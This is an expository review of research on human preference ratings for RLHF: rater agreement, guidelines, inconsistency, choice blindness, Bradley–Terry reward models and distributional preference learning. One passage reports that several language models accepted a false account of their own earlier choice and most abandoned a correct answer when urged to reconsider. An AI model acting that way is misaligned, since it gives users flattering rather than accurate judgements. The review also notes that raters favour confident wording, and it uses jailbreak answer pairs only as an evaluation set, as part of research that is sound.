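A kappa of 0.78 shows that Röttger's raters applied the guidelines in much the same way, but not that the posts they labelled hateful were hateful. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats labels as measurements of an underlying concept. It calls a label reliable if the measurement can be repeated, and valid if it captures the intended concept. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability only.

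If a company's guidelines define the more helpful answer as the shorter one, three raters will agree on nearly every case, because anyone can see which answer is shorter. Kappa will be close to 1, but the labels will measure length rather than helpfulness, and a model trained on them will learn to give short answers even to people who are grieving.

Real guidelines are seldom this bad, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree while they all misinterpret the concept, share a flawed assumption, or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A guideline that counts every use of a slur as hate speech would produce high agreement, partly because raters would all wrongly flag people who use a reclaimed slur about themselves.

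Raters without guidelines can also agree on a wrong interpretation of the criteria. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater's answers may be perfectly consistent, but they don't measure what the researchers intended. If most raters read the word that way, they will also agree with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters how they interpret the criteria, since consistency checks can't detect the problem.

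In the objective paradigm, low agreement signals a problem, so raising agreement removes one obstacle to good data. But someone still has to compare the labels with evidence from outside the guidelines. Experts trained on the same guidelines won't provide that evidence, because they will repeat the guidelines' mistakes. People who have been the target of hate speech might provide it, and so might users who can report whether an answer solved their problem.

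### From hateful posts to chatbot answers

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers gave guidelines to a random subset of raters and had all the raters judge the same language-model responses. Two studies come fairly close.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) studied queries that leave out what the user needs. Evaluators compared pairs of model responses either with or without added context, given as follow-up questions and answers. For the family dispute, these might show that the brother wants to repair the relationship and has already tried calling. With this context, the ranking of two models could reverse, and evaluators seemed to rely less on superficial features of the responses. They also agreed much more often when one response met more of the user's stated needs than the other.

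Context partly serves as a guideline, because raters can use it to decide what to look for. But it changes with every query and describes what a particular user needs, whereas guidelines give the designers' standard for all queries. The result makes it plausible that guidelines could change which response wins, but it is not a test of whether they do.

The other study, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), tested instructions on preference pairs, but the pairs were short stretches of driving in a simple game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its goal. A person can prefer the stretch that has collected more points so far, or the one with better decisions about how to reach the goal. Training people to judge by one of these standards brought their choices close to it.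 Changing only the wording of the question also shifted choices, though not significantly for every standard and setting. When people had to apply their training to a new domain, they no longer followed one of the standards, perhaps because the training had tired them.

This is direct evidence that instructions can change which option raters choose, even when the goals of the game stay the same. But a driving game is an easy case because anyone who knows the scoring can calculate which route is better by either standard, which isn't possible when judging which of two answers is kinder.

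Guidelines would probably raise agreement about chatbot answers too. They raised it in Röttger's hate speech study by settling cases that raters would otherwise have decided for themselves, and that effect isn't specific to hate speech. A rise to 0.78 is much less likely, because Röttger's raters answered a yes-or-no question about posts of at most 140 characters, while someone comparing two chatbot answers has to weigh several qualities at once. Stiennon's raters, who had detailed guidelines and training, agreed on 72 per cent of their two-way comparisons of summaries, which is a kappa of about 0.44 with chance agreement at 50 per cent.

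Guidelines may shift judgments less when people compare two answers. In the studies by Ross, Balagopalan and Kern, people judged one item at a time and decided whether it was bad enough to earn a label. Instructions that make everyone slightly stricter will change many such labels. In a comparison, the extra strictness applies to both answers, so the winner may stay the same. Ross and colleagues found some sign of this. The definition changed how many tweets people would ban, but the tweets that people most often called hate speech were largely the same with and without it, with a correlation of 0.9. Such shifts should therefore appear mainly in ratings and in yes-or-no questions, such as OpenAI's questions about whether an output denigrated a protected class.

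Guidelines are more likely to change which answer wins a comparison when they change how raters weigh one quality against another. For instance, a guideline that puts brevity above sympathy favors the blunt answer to the brother over the warm one.

Companies may have run the missing experiment privately, since they revise their instructions and can see how the ratings change, but outsiders have little information to study. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public reports and product documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for anyone to evaluate the resulting systems meaningfully.

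To test whether guidelines also change what raters answer, researchers could repeat Röttger's design with pairs of chatbot answers and add a fourth group that is asked for objective judgements but gets no guidelines. They would need to report how often each answer won in each group, as well as kappa, because two groups can agree equally well among themselves and still prefer different answers.

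## What do ratings given without guidelines measure?

Experiments with hate speech and a driving game have shown that instructions can change raters' answers. Raters who get no criteria still judge by some standard, which researchers have tried to infer from patterns in the ratings. Researchers have also asked some people to rate the same thing twice. Developers may learn little about what a person values from an answer that changes within days.

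### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared overall ratings with separate checks for errors. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusal to answer a reasonable request. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. People wrote some of them, and the rest came from models that are long outdated.

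The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual mistakes and misreported information from the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the texts.

The low weight on factual mistakes could mean that raters didn't mind them or didn't notice them. A false claim in a news summary is harder to spot than a refusal. A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters do miss errors. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write more assertively or more cautiously, asked crowdworkers to look for errors, and checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual mistakes than the researchers did, especially in assertive texts. In cautious texts, the crowdworkers reported more mistakes than usual, although the researchers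 found fewer than usual. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

These crowdworkers knew which errors to look for, so a lack of criteria can't explain why assertive wording misled them. Telling raters to check facts doesn't give them the time or knowledge to do it. Raters without criteria also gave higher overall scores to more assertive texts (a correlation of 0.68), but that result is harder to interpret because better answers may also sound more confident.

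Raters also found it hard to judge one quality at a time. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed them a text that answered a different request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less accurate, although their instructions said to judge accuracy regardless of the request. They may have formed a poor opinion of the whole text and then expected to find other faults in it.

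### How much of the answer do raters read?

Raters can also miss an error because they never reach it. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked what people read by blurring the text until raters moved the mouse over it. They recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs of responses from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, with three people per pair. Raters rarely skipped the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. Many apparently made up their minds partway through, so a false claim in the last paragraph may have little effect on which response they choose.

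Those raters had detailed instructions with good and bad examples, so skipping also happens when people are given guidelines. The blurring slowed people down, which may have made them skip more than usual. The raters agreed little about which response was better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25), but those who agreed had read about as much of the text as those who didn't.

### Length, lists and refusals

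PRISM's raters had no criteria for a good response, so its ratings are a better guide to what unguided raters reward. Kirk and colleagues first read cases where replies from GPT-4 had competed with replies from Cohere's Command model. They noted features that might explain the scores, then tested them on all the replies. Replies scored higher if they were longer, had numbered points or ended in a question. Line breaks and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered scores, and outright refusals lowered them more.

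Together, these features explained about 6 per cent of the variance in the scores. The rest could come from what the replies said, what people had asked, how each person used the slider, or chance. PRISM's ratings therefore reflect more than a taste for long replies with numbered points.

However, a feature that explains little of the variance in individual scores can still affect which model ranks higher. Suppose a refusal lowers a reply's score by 30 points, and one model refuses 25% of the time while another refuses 5% of the time. Refusals then lower the first model's average score by 7.5 points and the second's by 1.5. This 6-point gap is small compared with the differences between individual scores, but it could separate several models in a ranking, because much of the variation between individual scores averages out over thousands of replies.

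Unguided ratings from different sources can also rank the same models differently. Kirk and colleagues applied one ranking method to PRISM and to votes from Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's public comparison site, where visitors also decide for themselves which answer is better. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, while some open models, such as the small Zephyr-7B, did significantly better. The researchers suggest this may be because Arena users bring more coding and practical tasks, because PRISM's participants were more varied and discussed more controversial subjects, or because the two groups had different incentives. They didn't test these explanations against one another.

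Rankings also shifted within PRISM. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States. Some of these shifts may be noise, since random samples of 100 participants didn't clearly separate the top ten models. But if any are real, the model people prefer when they rate without guidelines depends on who they are and what they talk about.

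In 2024 Chatbot Arena's operators began publishing rankings adjusted for style. They added differences in length and formatting to the statistical model behind the rankings, to estimate how often each chatbot would win if the answers were alike in both.

### Features that researchers didn't think of

Researchers can adjust only for features they have identified. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva and colleagues used software to find candidate features in responses, then tested whether those features predicted people's choices. They also warned that conclusions about what people prefer can vary between datasets, depending on the prompts and raters.

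Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) repeat this warning in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, and their results illustrate it. They studied how researchers chose between pairs of answers to scientific questions in two datasets, SciArena and ResearchQA. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over the other answer on a given feature grew by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.

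| Feature of the answer | SciArena (12,249 comparisons) | ResearchQA (169 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text's citations and the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | no significant effect | +21.4 |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | no significant effect |

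In both datasets, people tended to choose answers that drew on more varied sources but contained fewer citations. They favoured longer answers only in ResearchQA. But every ResearchQA comparison involved the same two models, so if one wrote answers that were both longer and better, the apparent preference for length could really be a preference for quality. Hou and colleagues stress that all these results are correlations.

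They also observe that many preference datasets don't fully specify how raters should judge. This is especially common when the raters are experts, because the people collecting the data don't think it's their place to tell experts what to consider. They expect the reward model to learn the experts' criteria from their choices. But experts take shortcuts too, and a reward model can't distinguish a considered judgement about sources from a quick impression that an answer looks well referenced.

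### When there is no opinion to report

Ghafouri and colleagues question an assumption behind all these analyses, that raters have preferences to explain. They draw on about sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave answers that had little to do with each other. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Surveys can reduce them by offering "I don't know" as an option, but an earlier review by Kirk and colleagues found that most preference tasks don't even let raters reject both answers.

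A constructed preference is different because the person does have relevant views but combines them only when asked. A rater judging the two answers to the brother who refused to lend his sister money might remember a quarrel of their own on Monday and choose the warm answer. On Thursday the same rater might notice how long the warm answer takes to reach its advice and choose the blunt one. Both considerations matter to this rater, and the choice depends on which comes to mind. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people could choose one option yet put a higher value on the one they had rejected. Some of the mismatch that Bansal and colleagues found between ratings and comparisons may have the same cause.

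Raters may also disagree only because they interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, one as practical and another as emotionally supportive. Developers who mistake this for a difference in values might build a model that adapts to each person, when a clearer question would have resolved the disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks for telling these cases apart. Researchers can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or reverse the order of the options. They can also compare the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. A changed answer to an identical item suggests that the rater had no opinion, while a change after rewording suggests a constructed preference. These checks don't detect whether raters read a word differently, but researchers can look for that by interviewing raters or by testing whether particular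 questions work differently in different groups.

The simplest of these checks adds little work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the earlier answer.

### Asking the same person again

Few preference datasets contain repeated items, but PRISM has some because people sometimes typed the same message twice and got the same reply from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They sorted these cases by judging whether a person could plausibly have a preference about the exchange.

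| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the reply | 4 | A reply that only repeated the participant's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

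The table can't show how common such changes are, because the researchers looked only at cases where the scores had changed. They also couldn't observe what participants were thinking. Once they had decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, they almost had to classify a large change in its score as a non-attitude.

PRISM's design suggests another explanation for some of these cases. Participants scored the opening replies side by side, so someone might give a plain "Hi there!" 100 when the other replies are worse and 10 when they are much friendlier. Their preferences would be stable, but the score would depend on the other replies shown.

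The study gives two conflicting figures for how often PRISM participants were inconsistent. The rate is 19.9 per cent of similar pairs in the main results but 54.9 per cent in a robustness check in the appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold and a much larger set of pairs. The larger set may include different replies to the same prompt, which people can reasonably score differently.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, has a more direct test. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information and one without, and chose the one they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent.

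| Original choice | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |

People choosing at random would have matched their first choice at most half the time, so these preferences were fairly unstable but far from meaningless. With so few comparisons, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, and the difference between strong and weak preferences could be chance. Still, people changed their minds surprisingly often, given that they were judging answers to their own questions and knew what they had wanted better than any hired rater could.

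Retests also help to explain disagreement between people. Suppose all raters have the same mixed feelings about the brother, and each picks the warm answer 80 per cent of the time. Two different raters will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so will one rater who is asked twice. Without retests, a researcher might mistake the disagreement between raters for a difference in values. Researchers can attribute disagreement to lasting differences between people only if people agree with themselves more often than they agree with one another.

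### Inconsistent judgements of harm

In the PluriHarms dataset, people score how harmful a request to a model is, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters from this dataset changed 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts and moved average ratings by about 13 points. These figures are for ratings of requests rather than chatbot answers, and neither comes from PRISM.

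PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the team looked for requests with similar meanings and judged three of the seven pairs they found to be equivalent. Across those three pairs, 16.7 per cent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24 per cent for two requests about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, and one rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. It was 5 per cent for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

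To measure inconsistency across the whole dataset, the team grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of the rater's scores in random groups of the same size}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores requests on the same theme more alike than requests picked at random, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference. The team then split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five, and recorded whether most of each panel scored a request above 50.

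According to the main text, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests. In the appendix, which gives counts instead, verdicts differed from those of panels drawn from everyone for 17 requests when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. Verdicts changed even when only the less consistent raters were kept, which suggests that some of the changes came from using a different group of people.

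In the detailed results, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The abstract presents this 13-point gap as the effect of filtering, but if the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the data towards leniency, because the raters with the highest ratios also gave the lowest harm scores. But the ratio may partly measure leniency itself. For example, a strict rater might score five requests about cruelty to animals, ranging from mild teasing to graphic abuse, all above 90, while a more lenient rater gives the mildest 20 and the worst 100. If the two raters' scores on other themes vary equally widely, the lenient rater gets the higher ratio, even if they read more carefully and would give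 the same scores next week.

### Defending a choice that wasn't made

If people build preferences on the spot, they may not notice when somebody swaps their choice for another. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method called choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps.

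Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose the better of two chatbot responses, 20 times each. In four of each person's trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, labelled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. Shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

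This doesn't mean that 91 per cent of preferences are unstable, because Wu tested whether people noticed a swap, not whether they would make the same choice again. Participants also couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their reasons. Some probably noticed a swap but didn't report it. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Crowdworkers whose pay depends on approval have little reason to tell a researcher about an apparent error on the website.

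The experiment is a bigger problem for researchers who use written explanations to learn why people chose an answer, which is partly why PRISM and Community Alignment collected comments. Some of Wu's participants gave specific reasons for choices they hadn't made, so a detailed explanation doesn't prove that those reasons led to the choice.

Replacing people with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose between two responses and explain their choice, then told them they had picked the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. Some models accepted it much more often when they couldn't refer to their written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, most gave in, at a median rate of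 91.4 per cent across the thirteen models tested this way.

### Can a changeable rating still be useful?

Some patterns that look like bias may be what people want. A numbered list, for instance, can be easier to follow. If people like lists, adjusting a ranking for formatting removes part of their preference from it. The adjusted ranking is useful for comparing the content of answers, but it isn't necessarily closer to what users prefer.

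One way to tell a taste from a mistake is to ask whether the rater would keep their choice after learning what influenced it. Someone who prefers lists would probably still prefer them, but someone who trusted a false claim because it sounded confident would probably want to change their answer. The same feature can lead to either a taste or a mistake, since a rater may like a long answer because it is thorough or may only assume that it is.

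A preference that changes can also carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. With enough ratings, a model could learn that people lean towards that answer. The researchers object when the variation reflects no preference or follows something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. More data reduces random variation, but if people consistently favour the first answer, more data only makes the error look more certain.

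Removing inconsistent raters may also remove people whose views differ from the majority's. In PluriHarms, age, ethnicity, politics and other characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't have excluded an entire demographic group, although small effects are possible. But the filter would have excluded many of the lenient raters, who may sincerely think that fewer requests are harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the models trained on the data.

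Filtering by strength of preference has a similar drawback. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" choices for training and testing its model. This gave a clearer signal but removed the close cases, which a chatbot will also have to handle.

### Would guidelines make ratings more stable?

None of these studies compared raters who had guidelines with raters who didn't, so they can't show that missing guidelines make ratings unstable. A randomised experiment like Röttger's could test this if every group judged the same items again a few days later.

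The evidence suggests that guidelines would help with some problems more than others. They could define "helpful", which should reduce disagreement caused by different readings of the word. They could also say how to weigh practical advice against sympathy, so that the choice depends less on what comes to mind that day. They are less likely to make people read to the end or spot false claims in confident prose, because de Langis and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues observed those failures in raters who had instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so careless raters can't account for all of them.

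Guidelines could make raters more consistent without making their preferences clearer. If a guideline said that any polite reply to "Hello" deserves 100, the participant who gave 10, 50 and 100 would become perfectly consistent but might still have no opinion about greetings.

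## What does a model trained on the ratings learn?

A reward model has only the recorded choices to learn from, whether raters made them carefully, on a whim or by following a guideline. Most reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

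$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent. Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing, so a score means something only in comparison with another. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If a share $p$ of raters chose A over B, and there are no other data, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds:

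$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

### From votes to scores

Suppose a user asks whether a herbal tea will cure her cough. Answer A correctly says there is no good evidence that it will. Answer B is warmer and says many people find the tea soothing, but avoids the question. Three groups of 100 raters compare the answers.

| Raters | Choose A | Choose B | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines; 60 value accuracy most, 40 value warmth | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
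| A guideline makes accuracy decisive | 95 | 5 | 2.94 |
| No guidelines; a new group of people | 45 | 55 | −0.20 |

The guideline makes the gap about seven times larger. Without it, whether the gap is positive or negative depends on which raters are in the group. Adding a guideline makes the result depend less on the choice of raters and more on what the guideline says, since a guideline that made warmth decisive could have produced a gap of −2.94.

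The gap measures how unevenly the votes split, not how strongly raters felt, so it doesn't show whether they held firm and opposite priorities or shared the same weak preference.

Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate a small gap. Rafailov and colleagues give a formula for the language model that best balances high scores against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This model's odds of giving A instead of B are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{(s_A - s_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the first group's ratings produce a model that gives A 60 per cent of the time, as often as raters chose it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the model gives A 98 per cent of the time with the first group's ratings and 12 per cent with the third group's, though the groups differ by only 15 votes out of 100.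 Real training only approximates this formula, and a reward model learns from many pairs at once, but small majorities can still have large effects.

### When the reason for a choice is missing

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or how they understood the question.

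Hidden context can change which response gets the highest score. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The training data contain every pair equally often.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
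| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that 58 per cent of people would choose B over A, but only 40 per cent did.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score that here amounts to the average in the table. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rates have the same total as its actual win rates, which is 1.4 for B and 1.2 for A. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so B must have a higher score than A. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score.

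Nobody ranks response C first, but including it in the data puts B ahead of A, because A loses to C 40 per cent of the time and B never does. Without C, A would score 0.41 higher than B.

A developer looking for a compromise might choose B deliberately, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent of raters put A last. But developers who train a reward model in the usual way adopt this voting rule without choosing it. The rule also lets raters get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. If the majority pretended to rank the responses A, C, B, the averages would be 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, and A would win.

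Comparisons also leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its raters come from well-off families. These raters prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority avoids a small inconvenience, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each response from comparisons alone. A guideline could tell well-off raters to consider students who need the grant, but only if its writer had thought of those students.

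### Do guidelines improve a reward model?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how much a reward model improved when raters had extra information. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added preference pairs from public datasets. Raters had checked which response in each pair was better, under three conditions.

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
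|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus the full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Language models wrote the notes in the second condition. They classified the task, described how objective and how controversial the choice was, listed the qualities a user would want, and wrote a guideline for that particular pair rather than a standard for every response. For the question about tea, the guideline could be that the better answer reports the medical evidence correctly.

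The experiment gives only weak evidence that the guidelines themselves helped. The same raters judged a different set of pairs in each condition, and Liu and colleagues had found that reward models trained on these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The guidelines and notes together added 0.7 points, barely more than that difference.

The full protocol's further gain of 2.1 points is harder to attribute to differences between the sets. But the protocol combined tools with more detailed rules for each kind of task, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. Raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, and both would help even a rater with no guidance about what makes an answer good.

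### What the benchmarks count as better

A reward-model benchmark contains responses already labelled as better or worse, and measures how often the model scores the better one higher. If the labels mostly depend on facts, raters who can look up facts will produce better training data.

Most of the seven benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' main results do lean this way. The table also shows results for reward models trained on two existing datasets. One contains about 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, which gives voters no criteria. The other is NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, whose raters worked from guidelines.

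| Benchmark | What it tests | Trained on Arena votes | Trained on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 74.5 | 83.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality, maths, safety, exact instructions and other skills | 52.2 | 56.8 |
| PPE Preference | Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes | 69.4 | 61.5 |
| PPE Correctness | Tasks with answers that can be checked | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness, as GPT-4 judged them by written principles | 57.3 | 59.8 |
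| RM-Bench | Small errors and resistance to misleading style | 58.4 | 66.3 |
| JudgeBench | Correct answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | 59.8 | 61.1 |
| Average | | 61.7 | 63.6 |

Only PPE Preference measures whether a reward model agrees with ordinary people judging by their own criteria. Training on the Arena data gave much better results there, partly because the benchmark's votes come from the same site. Training on guided data gave better results on five of the other six benchmarks and on average. The exception was PPE Correctness, so unguided votes aren't always worse for training a model to identify correct answers. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and responses, so guidelines may not explain any of these gaps.

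The selection of training pairs could also favour guidance. Liu and colleagues classified about 75 per cent of their pairs as objective, gave priority to objective and uncontroversial ones, and discarded pairs when a rater couldn't decide. We can therefore learn a good deal from their results about checking facts and code, but little about how to answer the brother who refused to lend his sister money. The comparison of the three conditions gives only average scores, so we can't tell whether guidelines helped with matters of taste.

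In an early experiment, the same team mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, and reward models tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Stating the preference behind each pair helped to avoid this. The team left the experiment out of its main results because it hadn't studied the effect enough, but there is a plausible explanation. If half the raters reward accuracy and the other half warmth, these qualities cancel out in the data, and any habit the two halves share, such as choosing tidy lists, becomes the easiest pattern to learn.

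### Whom the standard leaves out

The guideline about tea raised the vote for A from 60 to 95, but the data no longer show that 35 of those 95 raters would have preferred B. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol makes raters more consistent but may fail to capture minority preferences.

Unguided data keep those votes, but a single score still can't satisfy everyone. Suppose the first group's 100 raters all use the chatbot. If it always gives A, 60 of them get the answer they prefer. If it copies the split in the ratings by giving A at random 60 per cent of the time, only 52 do on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). Preserving the disagreement helps these users only if the chatbot can predict which answer each of them wants.

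The choice of raters therefore affects how well the model serves everyone else. Kirk and colleagues examine this in one of PRISM's case studies. They also recruited samples matched to the British and American censuses on age, gender and ethnicity so that researchers could study whole populations. They object to pooling everyone's ratings indiscriminately, because the result presents the circumstances of particular raters as universal.

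### Scores with a spread

One way to preserve disagreement is to train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each response, and the chance that A beats B becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

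where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread means that raters' choices about a response vary in ways its text doesn't explain. More data won't necessarily reduce the spread, because it reflects missing information about the raters, not a shortage of ratings.

The researchers tested the method on Bai and colleagues' data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They gave the reward model no information about which criterion a rater had used. They then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

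| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the table predicts the probability of each of several possible scores instead of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Cautious scoring ranks responses by the bottom 1 per cent of their predicted scores instead of the average. For the version that predicts $\mu$ and $\sigma$, this is about $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. A harmful answer with an average of 2 and a spread of 1.5 would get −1.5, so it would rank below a safe answer with an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5, which would get −0.2. Without cautious scoring, the distributional model preferred harmful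 answers more often than the standard one did.

The method also detected that the data mixed two questions. In the version with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the researchers combined the two datasets. A developer could use a low figure as a warning that raters may be interpreting an instruction differently, though careless rating would lower it too.

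Cautious scoring suits jailbreaks because the harmful answer is the one the two groups of raters disagree about. On a question such as abortion, it would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes, which might be fair or just bland. The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

### A reward model for each rater

Personalised reward models go further by learning different scores for different people. This requires data that record who gave each rating, as PRISM and Community Alignment do. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used both datasets to test whether the individual part of such a model adds anything. Their method calculates rater $u$'s score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

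$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x, y)$ is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and $V$ contains a small set of patterns that raters might reward or penalise. All raters share the weights $\bar{w}$, and $\delta_u$ records how rater $u$ differs from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how well the model predicts choices from shared preferences alone.

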